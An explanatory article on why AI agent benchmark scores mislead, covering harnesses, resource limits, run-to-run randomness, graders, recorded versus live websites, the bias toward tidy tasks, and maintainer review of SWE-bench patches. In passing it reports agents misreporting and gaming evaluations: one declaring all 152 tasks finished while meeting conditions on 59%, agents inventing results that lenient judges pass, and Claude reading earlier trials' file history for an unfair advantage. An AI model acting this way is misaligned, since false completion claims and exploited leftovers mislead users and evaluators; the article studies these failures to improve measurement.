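# How task choice, success rules and changing websites distort AI agent benchmark scores

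## What is an agent benchmark, and how does a run become a score?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a programming interface. An agent benchmark consists of a set of tasks, the software in which agents attempt them, and a procedure for deciding which attempts succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs that users reported in open-source Python projects. In Terminal-Bench, they do technical jobs at a command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and companies consult them when choosing one. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but they cannot meet every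 aim of evaluation.

A score is usually the percentage of tasks an agent completed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that it is the output of a pipeline, not a direct measurement of ability. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar idea as a formula: the score on question i in run t equals f(Task_i, Agent, Env, Scorer), where Env is the environment the agent works in. A change in any of these four inputs can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

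### One ticket, from instruction to percentage

Suppose one of the 100 tasks in a benchmark is to book the cheapest refundable train ticket from York to Edinburgh for one adult on Friday morning.

The instruction is the text the agent receives, and its author must decide how specific to make it. Suppose the railway sells a £48 ticket that it refunds for a £10 fee and a £55 ticket that it refunds in full. If the author had the £55 ticket in mind but wrote only "refundable", every agent that buys the £48 ticket fails, and adding the word "fully" would change the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, where a task could tell the agent to write a script without naming a file path, while the tests assumed a particular one.

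The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the booking site with its timetable, fares and customer accounts, and the computer that runs the browser. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likens a task to a timed exam and counts its processor, memory and time limits among its parts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much resource limits affect scores. Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's limits to no cap, and kept everything else constant. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the loosest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within noise. Beyond that, the agent could install large software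 packages and run programs that need a lot of memory, and it began to solve tasks it had failed before. Tighter limits favour methods that use fewer resources, so tight and loose limits produce different scores, though either is fair to test. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, so the 6-point difference applies to an older edition.

A language model only produces text. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that turns this text into clicks and keystrokes, returns the resulting page, and supplies instructions and memory. In the ticket task, the harness determines whether the model receives a picture of the fare table or its underlying code, and whether the first train's price is still available to the model when it reaches the tenth train.

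How much memory an agent keeps can change its score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the agent has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results for one OpenAI model in two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize defends using both, arguing that the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model achieves with the features its maker designed for it.

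A harness's effect on the score can also depend on the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two harnesses and found a gap of about 20 points. Most of the gap closed when they allowed 32 times the standard time, because the weaker harness was mainly slow.

A trial is one independent attempt by one agent at one task. Models pick their words partly at random, so the agent may sort the fares by price in one trial and overlook the cheapest in the next. The benchmark's user chooses how many trials to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, harness and randomness setting. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness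 to zero did not remove the spread, because the computing systems that run the models introduce small numerical differences. All three models tested have public parameters, and other models may vary more or less. Still, when each agent has been run only once, a two-point lead is weak evidence that one is better.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded, and its designer chooses what counts as evidence. When an agent finishes with the message "I have booked your ticket", a grader can accept the message or look for the reservation in the railway's database. In a similar example about a flight-booking agent, Anthropic treats only the reservation as the outcome. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' claims to have finished with logs of each meaningful action on six mock websites, including one for rail tickets. One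 combination of model and harness declared all 152 tasks finished but had met the conditions on only 59% of them. The designer also decides how much of a task must be right. In one WebPageBench rail task, an agent that picks the wrong tariff but meets the other six conditions scores zero.

Then comes the average. If a benchmark has N tasks and the agent gets m trials at each, with c_i successes on task i, the usual score is (1/N) × Σ(c_i/m), the success rate on each task averaged over all the tasks. Three successes in five trials at the ticket task contribute 0.6. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes Terminal-Bench scores in these terms: the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several repetitions of the whole set. (Some benchmarks instead count a task as solved if any one of several trials succeeds, which raises the number.)

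Even a plain average requires a decision about how to count trials that crashed. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks five times each, with 235 of the 500 trials succeeding and 30 crashing because a test machine ran out of memory. The score is 235/500, or 47%, if the crashes count as failures, and 235/470, or 50%, if they are excluded. Excluding them avoids penalizing the agent for a machine fault, but the 50% is too high if most of those trials would have failed anyway, as Anthropic found for tasks that crashed under its strictest limits.

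The public sees a single number, often beside a rival's, and the publisher chooses both. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a widely repeated comparison set its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against 7.8% for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.9% came from the richer harness and the 7.8% from the standard one, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* by TNW, a technology news site that had itself printed the pair without that caveat. In the standard harness, Astra still leads by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

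### Why an agent is harder to grade than a multiple-choice test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes problems with agent benchmarks to their complex set-up and to results that have no fixed form. The set-up includes an environment and tools that can themselves be faulty, and the result may be a paragraph, a program or an altered file. A multiple-choice test is simpler because the marker only compares each answer with a key, and taking the test doesn't change the questions.

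An agent can find the right ticket by searching by date, opening a fare calendar or querying the railway's programming interface. A grader that accepts only one sequence of clicks will fail good work, and Anthropic advises designers to grade what the agent produced, not the steps it took. However, Dong and colleagues warn that checking only the outcome can reward a result that looks correct but came from an invalid shortcut. A check of the final reservation would also miss an agent that first bought the wrong ticket and cancelled it at the customer's expense.

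A task may also have several correct end states. If two trains on Friday morning share the lowest refundable fare and the customer did not ask for a window seat, the grader has to accept several different reservations. Designers do not always foresee every correct outcome. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written while, in the company's view, serving the customer better. An airline might argue that the agent deserved to fail, and checking the database cannot resolve that disagreement.

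The agent also changes the environment as it works. An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong Friday, carries into every later page. If the agent buys the last seat at £55, the correct answer for the next trial is a different train unless someone resets the site. Leftovers from earlier trials can also help an agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history of files from previous trials.

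Zhu and colleagues, whose paper sets out an Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark makers and users, reduce a sound evaluation to two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader returns "pass" if and only if the agent really did the task. Put together, they form a chain:

ability ⇔ task done ⇔ "pass"

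Either link can break in the ticket task. Suppose the site happens to list the cheapest refundable fare first on every page. An agent that always clicks the top "Buy" button then gets the right ticket without comparing any prices. The grader is correct to pass it, but the agent lacks the ability the task is meant to test, so task validity fails. Now suppose the site lists fares in random order and the grader checks the fare but not the date. An agent that books the right fare for the wrong date passes without having done the task, so outcome validity fails. This second error is called a false pass; a false fail is when the grader fails an agent that did the task. Zhu and colleagues found task validity problems in seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, and outcome validity problems also in seven.

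Benchmark makers catch some of these errors by running a reference solution, which is known to be correct, through the grader. If a scripted purchase of the £55 ticket passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one right answer. This test doesn't show whether the grader accepts the other right answers or rejects the Saturday ticket. Failed trials can also reveal a broken task. When a leading model fails every one of many trials, Anthropic suspects a problem with the task before a weakness in the agent.

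Evaluators choose among several ways of grading:

- A string match compares the agent's answer with a stored text, so a grader that expects "£55.00" may reject "55 pounds".
- A check of the final state inspects what the agent left behind, here the reservation in the railway's database.
- Unit tests are small programs that run the agent's code and compare its results with the expected ones.
- A model as judge is a second language model that applies written criteria to the answer or to the record of the trial, which suits open-ended work but can produce different verdicts on the same material.
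- Human review leaves the verdict to a person, often an expert, and costs enough that Anthropic recommends using it sparingly, to validate the other graders.

Even a grader that only compares numbers can score answers wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, in part because the grader penalised "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, but the company does not say how much each change contributed.

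### Recorded, sandboxed and live environments

How repeatable a score is depends heavily on where the task takes place. Some benchmarks use a recorded environment, which consists of saved web pages. *WebForge* (2026) describes how this works in Mind2Web, which has 2,350 tasks from 137 websites. The agent receives a saved page and has to predict the next action. Researchers can repeat such a test exactly and cover many sites at little cost. But if the agent clicks on something that nobody clicked during the recording, there is no saved page to show the result. *WebRetriever* (2026) also notes that recordings don't capture well how an agent explores and copes with change. Emelyanov and colleagues add that matching an agent's steps against a recording scores the path instead of the outcome.

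A sandboxed environment is a closed copy or simulation that the benchmark's makers control. WebArena, with 812 tasks on four self-contained web applications, is a standard example. In a sandboxed railway the agent can click anything and complete the purchase, the grader can read the database, and the makers can restore every seat before the next trial. They can also vary one detail at a time. WebPageBench can present the same rail task with a pop-up calendar or with a field for typing the date, under an identical instruction and identical conditions for success. Realism suffers, though, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) objects that simulated sites offer few designs and a narrow range of interactions. (That paper also files recorded pages under "sandboxed"; usage in this field is not settled.)

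A live environment consists of real websites and online services that the benchmark's makers don't control. WebVoyager tests agents on 15 such websites, and a live ticket task would run on the railway's own site with that day's fares. Live sites expose agents to variety that simulations leave out, but the makers can't keep the task fixed. A fare change can make the stored answer wrong, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out, can stop the agent from reaching the timetable. *TimeWarp* (2026) lists both problems among the obstacles to testing on the live web and predicts that sites will become more restrictive.

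Agent scores mislead in three main ways. Benchmark makers favour tasks that a program can score easily, and those tasks may not resemble the work people want done. The rule for success may give credit for unfinished work or allow several attempts, so the same agent can get very different scores depending on the rule. The websites and tools used in the tasks also change after a benchmark is released, so an unchanged agent can get a different score later.

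## Why do agent benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score?

The train-ticket task suits a grading program because a careful author can write an instruction that leaves nothing to guess. People who ask someone else to arrange their travel are often less precise: "Sort out my Edinburgh trip. My sister may come too, and see whether the railway will refund the ticket I missed last week." An author would have to cut most of that request to turn it into a benchmark task.

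### What an automatic grader rules out

Whoever writes a grading program has to settle the goal before the trial starts, so tasks with unclear goals are left out. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example in their rules for choosing tasks for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it gives a grader no objective target. They accept a request to rebuild an existing game in a named program because a script can compare its maps, characters and events with the original's. The rebuilding task still takes skill, but it doesn't require anyone to decide what would be fun to play.

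Benchmarks also leave out quality that only an expert can judge, for the same reason. A program can confirm that a report has the right totals, but not that it would persuade a board, and code can pass its tests even if a project's maintainers would reject it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, write of their own task set that scoring by code restricts the format of solutions and tends to reduce open-endedness and the need for value judgments.

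A stored answer also has to stay correct, so AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes only questions whose answers don't change with time. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasonable compromise but points out that it excludes questions about current information and tasks that end in an action instead of an answer.

Next, the environment must return to its starting state before every trial. This rules out irreversible acts, such as paying with real money or emailing a real customer. A sandbox can imitate them, but a mistake there harms nobody. Very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, which Kwa and colleagues attribute partly to how expensive it is to pay people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Benchmarks also tend to leave out long waits. If the railway takes three days to answer a refund claim, most evaluators won't pay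 for a test machine to sit idle until the reply comes. Even Sun and colleagues, whose experts submit projects that took them days or weeks, stop each run after five hours.

A benchmark task needs complete instructions because the agent usually has nobody to ask. This rules out tasks that involve finding out what a client wants or that depend on knowing the organisation. SWE-bench Verified includes only bug reports that were well specified and that a program could check. Xue and colleagues likewise dropped tasks with vague instructions from their own benchmark. METR ran a small test without this filter, using five issues from one of its own code repositories. One issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes, while an outside contractor needed 93 minutes and three AI models failed every time in about 30 runs. This is only one issue, and the models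 are old, but it shows how much a five-minute job can depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Finally, trials that involve other people are hard to repeat. A human ticket clerk might refuse a refund on Monday and grant it on Tuesday. Automatically graded benchmarks therefore rarely include negotiation, interviewing or coordination with colleagues. None of METR's tasks requires an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents.

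These requirements compound. Let s be the share of some job's tasks that meet all of them. The agent's success rate across the whole job is then

s × p_tidy + (1 − s) × p_untidy,

and the benchmark measures only p_tidy. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each of the four requirements spares 70% of the work independently of the others. That leaves 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the agent succeeds at 80% of the tidy work and 30% of the rest, it succeeds at 42% of the job. The benchmark would report 80%, and the report would be accurate. An automatic grader cannot supply the 30%, because the untidy tasks are the ones it cannot score.

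Training may widen the gap between p_tidy and p_untidy. A program can score all of METR's tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best on such tasks. Because automatic scoring also makes tasks easy to practise on, developers can raise p_tidy without doing much for p_untidy. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that two leading models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and lowest in education. They think this likely reflects, in part, the extra tool-use training models get in fields close to coding.

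### The case for tidy tasks

The plainest reason is that marking by program is much cheaper than marking by people. METR runs about eight trials per agent on each of 170 tasks, or about 1,360 trials, and a program can mark them for almost nothing. When METR asked people to mark solutions to its repository issues, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution and contractors took 8. At those rates, marking one agent's trials would take about 79 hours for maintainers or 181 for contractors, and longer projects would presumably take longer to mark. Evaluators who pay for human marking will be tempted to run each task only once, which makes their scores less reliable because results can vary by several points between runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues found.

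Human markers also disagree with each other. In the same exercise, the contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the maintainers'. Good human marking therefore needs insiders, who are scarce. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every run in their study, with a third to settle conflicts. A program gives the same file the same score every time, and sceptics can read its scoring rule.

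A fixed rule also keeps a judge's taste from affecting the score. Sun and colleagues reject any task that can only be scored by asking a model whether the result looks correct, and rework it until it produces something a script can check. When they can't avoid a model judge, as with a video clip or a rendered scene, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions and add up the answers with code.

The case for tidy tasks is strong for choosing between two agents that will do similar tidy work. It is weaker for predicting how an agent will perform in an office, because that depends on how far results on tidy tasks carry over to untidy ones.

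### METR's messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this within their own task set. They listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder than their tasks and to matter for AI agents. These include a limited resource the agent can use up, mistakes it cannot undo, an environment that changes by itself, real-time coordination, scoring criteria that are only partly given in the instructions, and no way to check an answer along the way. Two contractors and a researcher marked each property as present or absent in the software and machine-learning tasks that take a person at least a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of properties present, from 0 to 16.

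Longer tasks tend to be messier, so the researchers first had to allow for length. They predicted each agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a skilled person:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then subtracted the predicted success rate from the observed one and compared the difference with the messiness score.

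Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in the gap between actual and predicted success rates (R² = 0.251). The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. At 8.1 points per factor, a task with 8 factors would have a success rate about 39 points below that of an average task of the same length. Extending this estimate to 12 factors would be guesswork, because METR has no tasks that messy.

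On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off. Taken at face value, these results suggest that tidy tasks overstate how much agents can do but show about the right speed of improvement. However, code can score even the messier tasks in this set, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that no program can grade.

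Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR headlined the wrong result. It points out that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which METR itself says are more like real software work. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but the messier half also contains more of the long tasks, so the low figure reflects both mess and length. The 8.1-point estimate is an attempt to separate the two effects.

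Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are biased, because they chose properties that they thought would trouble the models of the time. The measured penalty may therefore be too large, and it may not apply to much older or newer models. One of their experiments also suggests that making a task messier for people may not make it harder for a model. They took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, scrambled the file and folder names, and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the name it had been given, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

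These results are out of date, since the data stop in May 2025. Later work on METR's method gives another reason for caution about the 8.1 points. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues' prediction assumes a linear rise throughout. If that assumption misjudges the difficulty of short tasks, the effect they attribute to messiness could be too large or too small.

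### WebVoyager against Online-Mind2Web

Web agents are a fuller example, because researchers tested several of them on harder tasks soon after their makers announced high scores. By early 2025, OpenAI and the makers of the open-source agent Browser Use reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which tests agents on 15 live websites. A language model had generated many of WebVoyager's tasks, starting from modified tasks from the older Mind2Web benchmark.

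Xue and colleagues suspected that WebVoyager's tasks were too easy, so they built a deliberately crude agent to test this. It searched Google, opened one of the results, looked for the answer and did nothing else on the site. They ran it on 100 of the tasks, spread across the benchmark's websites, and found by checking the results by hand that it had solved 51%.

The researchers then assembled Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Most come from Mind2Web, some of them rewritten or replaced because websites had changed, and 75 are new. They graded difficulty by how many steps a person needs: up to 5 for the 83 easy tasks, 6 to 10 for the 143 medium ones, and 11 or more for the 74 hard ones. The search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

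Six full agents then attempted all 300 tasks. The table gives their success rates in percent. Human reviewers scored the runs for the first two columns of figures. WebJudge, an automatic judge, scored the same runs for the other columns, using two different OpenAI models. The easy-task figures for the four weaker agents come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a web page that collects published scores.

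| Agent | Easy tasks, human | All tasks, human | All tasks, WebJudge on GPT-4o | All tasks, WebJudge on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 83.1 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SeeAct | 60.2 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | 55.4 | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | 49.4 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |

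Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The drop from about 90% has several possible causes, which the table helps to separate.

Task difficulty explains much of Operator's drop of nearly 30 points between the two benchmarks, since it still scored 83.1% on the easy tasks alone. It explains less of Browser Use's drop of about 60 points, because counting only the easy tasks recovers about 25 of those points. These are rough estimates, since nobody matched the easy tasks on one benchmark to those on the other. Xue and colleagues also started each agent on a specified site and told it not to use Google, which ruled out the shortcut their search agent had used.

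The judge probably accounts for part of what remains. Browser Use's makers graded their runs with WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that is given the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no record of its actions. When an agent invents a result in its answer, this judge often passes the run. Using GPT-4o, it agreed with human reviewers on 73.9% of Online-Mind2Web runs, and Xue and colleagues traced many of its errors to false passes of this kind. They did not have people regrade the original WebVoyager runs, so they say only that leniency may have contributed to the 90%.

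WebJudge, their replacement, first lists the requirements in the instruction. It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, keeps the relevant ones, and uses those and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's own answer. Agreement with people rose to 83.6% with GPT-4o as the judging model and 85.7% with o4-mini. But switching between those two models changes Operator's score by 13.5 points on identical runs, about half as much as its score dropped from WebVoyager.

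The effect of the number of websites is the hardest to isolate. Xue and colleagues point out that the same task can be much harder on one site than on another. Developers can also adapt an agent to 15 sites more easily than to 136. Both are good reasons to expect inflated scores on benchmarks with few sites. But no experiment in the study varied the number of sites while keeping difficulty and judge fixed, so the size of this effect wasn't measured.

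A year later, the successors of these agents also scored high on the harder benchmark, if their makers' figures are right. In April 2026, Steel.dev listed 97.0% for a commercial version of Browser Use and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Browser Use's maker had built its own judge, and OpenAI had not published its data. Two other entries at about 90% came with results for all 300 tasks, which outsiders can check. The highest score listed as human-reviewed is 78.7%, for Yutori's agent Navigator, which scored 64.7% under WebJudge. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In Yutori's tests, Claude 4.0 beat Claude 4.5 by 61.0% to 55.0% when humans reviewed the results, but lost by 47.7% to 59.3% under WebJudge.

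Princeton researchers who run the HAL leaderboard got much lower scores in their own tests. The best score on HAL's benchmark page, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.33%, for SeeAct running on GPT-5. HAL has stopped adding new models, so its results cover 2025 models in simple harnesses and can't be used to check the 2026 claims. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains Online-Mind2Web, now keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. Its rules require agents to start on the specified site and withhold their final answers from the judge.

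Some of the rise is surely real progress, since GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the models behind the agents of early 2025. But Online-Mind2Web is still a tidy benchmark. Its makers removed ambiguous instructions and sites that block automated visitors, and a person can finish most of its tasks in ten steps or fewer. *WebRetriever*, from July 2026, reports large differences between agents' results when they only have to navigate a site and their results when they must also extract information and complete the whole task. It concludes that navigation success alone is a poor guide to practical usefulness.

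### Benchmarks with a wider range of work

Other researchers have tried to widen the range of tasks by starting from occupations instead of software. Sun and colleagues grouped the computer-based occupations in the US government's classification into 55 subfields, from law to manufacturing, and used a language model to help match earlier benchmarks to them. Sixteen major benchmarks together missed 13 of the subfields. OSWorld, a test of desktop applications, covers only five, and the well-known coding benchmarks cover few more. GDPval, which draws on the occupations that contribute most to US economic output, and the Remote Labor Index, which takes its projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, cover more.

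| Benchmark | Approximate number of tasks | Subfields covered, of 55 | How it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 800 | 4 | checks of the final state |
| SWE-bench | 2,000 | 5 | unit tests |
| OSWorld | 400 | 5 | checks of the final state |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 100 | 6 | checks of the final state |
| Remote Labor Index | 250 | 14 | human experts |
| GDPval | 200 | 16 | human experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,500 | 55 | mostly scripts |

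Agents' Last Exam covers every subfield by design, because its makers listed the subfields first and then collected tasks for each. Its coverage is also thinner than the last row suggests. When the paper appeared in June 2026, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for quality control, and the published results come from about 150 public tasks.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval cover a wider range of work by using experts instead of an automatic grader. Their tasks are projects that take a professional hours or days. Experts can accept a design that nobody described in advance, so the tasks can include work with no single right answer, but the experts must be paid again for every new agent. Sun and colleagues kept automatic grading. More than 250 experts helped to develop their benchmark by submitting projects they had already completed in their jobs, and scripts compare the agent's files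 with the expert's. The benchmark includes architecture, film editing and factory machining at a low cost per grading, but the rule that excluded the original game with monsters still applies. The agent also works alone on a virtual machine from a written description, so it still can't ask a client questions.

Agents do far worse on this wider set. The best pairing of harness and model in the paper, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0%. On the 38 hardest tasks, no pairing completed more than one. The same Codex set-up scores 82% on Terminal-Bench but completed only 23.3% of the 105 tasks here that run on Linux and need no graphical desktop. The tasks are longer and harder as well as more varied, so variety alone does not explain the gap. GPT-6 Astra and other models released since June may well do better.

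Sun and colleagues also looked at why Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 failed on some tasks. In about three quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, which they attribute mainly to missing professional knowledge. Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but agents usually wrote scripts instead of opening it.

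## Would people accept the work that passes automatic tests?

A grader can work exactly as designed and still check only part of what a user needs. The best evidence on how much these gaps matter comes from software, because popular coding benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, whose maintainers can judge the agents' work.

SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The agent writes a patch (a set of edits to the code), and the grader runs two sets of tests on it, according to Epoch AI. The tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Those in the other set pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken the features they cover. Neither set checks whether the patch follows the project's style or duplicates an existing function. In real projects, a maintainer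 (someone responsible for the project) reads each patch and either merges it into the code or asks for changes.

### Eighteen tasks scored by tests and by hand

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares the two standards on 18 real tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness attempted each task without seeing the tests the human author had written for the same change. METR excluded trials in which the agent had found the human's solution online.

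The agent passed all the human-written tests in 38% of trials, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then picked one trial per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, looking for five kinds of fault that would stop a maintainer from merging the work. None of the 15 was ready to merge, even though four of them had passed every test.

| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
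|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed, so each one accounts for 25 points in the last column. Still, faults other than those in core function were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed. Some would be easy to prevent with a better prompt, but METR's prompt had already told the agent to run the projects' style checks.

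One task asked for a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed a thorough set of 26 tests, and METR judged its logic functionally identical to the human's. But it was wordier, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and didn't use the project's existing counting function. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

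The average estimated repair time was 26 minutes for the four patches that passed and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Doing the work from scratch had taken about 78 minutes. On these figures, patches that passed needed about 22 minutes less repair than those that failed, and repairing even a failed patch would take less time than starting from scratch. However, METR calls the estimates very rough, and its own staff made them, not the maintainers. Both projects are large and mature, with strict standards, and agents may do better where the standards are looser.

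### Maintainers review 296 patches

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four working maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 served as a check on the tests.

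METR put the patches in private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would. It told them that some patches came from people, but not which ones. But the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch were unavailable for such old versions of the code, and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because it hadn't set the agents up to write them.

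Maintainers can disagree about good work too. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them but rated them, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

METR uses the human patches to correct for this noise:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the agent's attempts that maintainers accept / 0.68

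A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. The test scores need no correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise. These averages suggest they would reject closer to four in ten with the adjustment and six in ten without it.

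Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if maintainers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of those that don't. Suppose they also accept 10% of those that don't. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches, so the share that deserved merging would be (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 52%, instead of 59%. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, which METR's standard error doesn't account for. At the two ends of that range, the gap would be about 16 or 30 points.

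The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Only a failure to fix the problem is clearly a false pass. A patch with clumsy code may still have fixed the bug, in which case the grader was right to pass it under the benchmark's own rule. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

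The choice of standard matters even more when METR converts scores into time horizons (the 50% task length h in Kwa and colleagues' formula). Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but about 8 minutes if it means the maintainers would accept the work. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but less sure of the exact values, because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

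The evidence that acceptance rates improve more slowly than test scores is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

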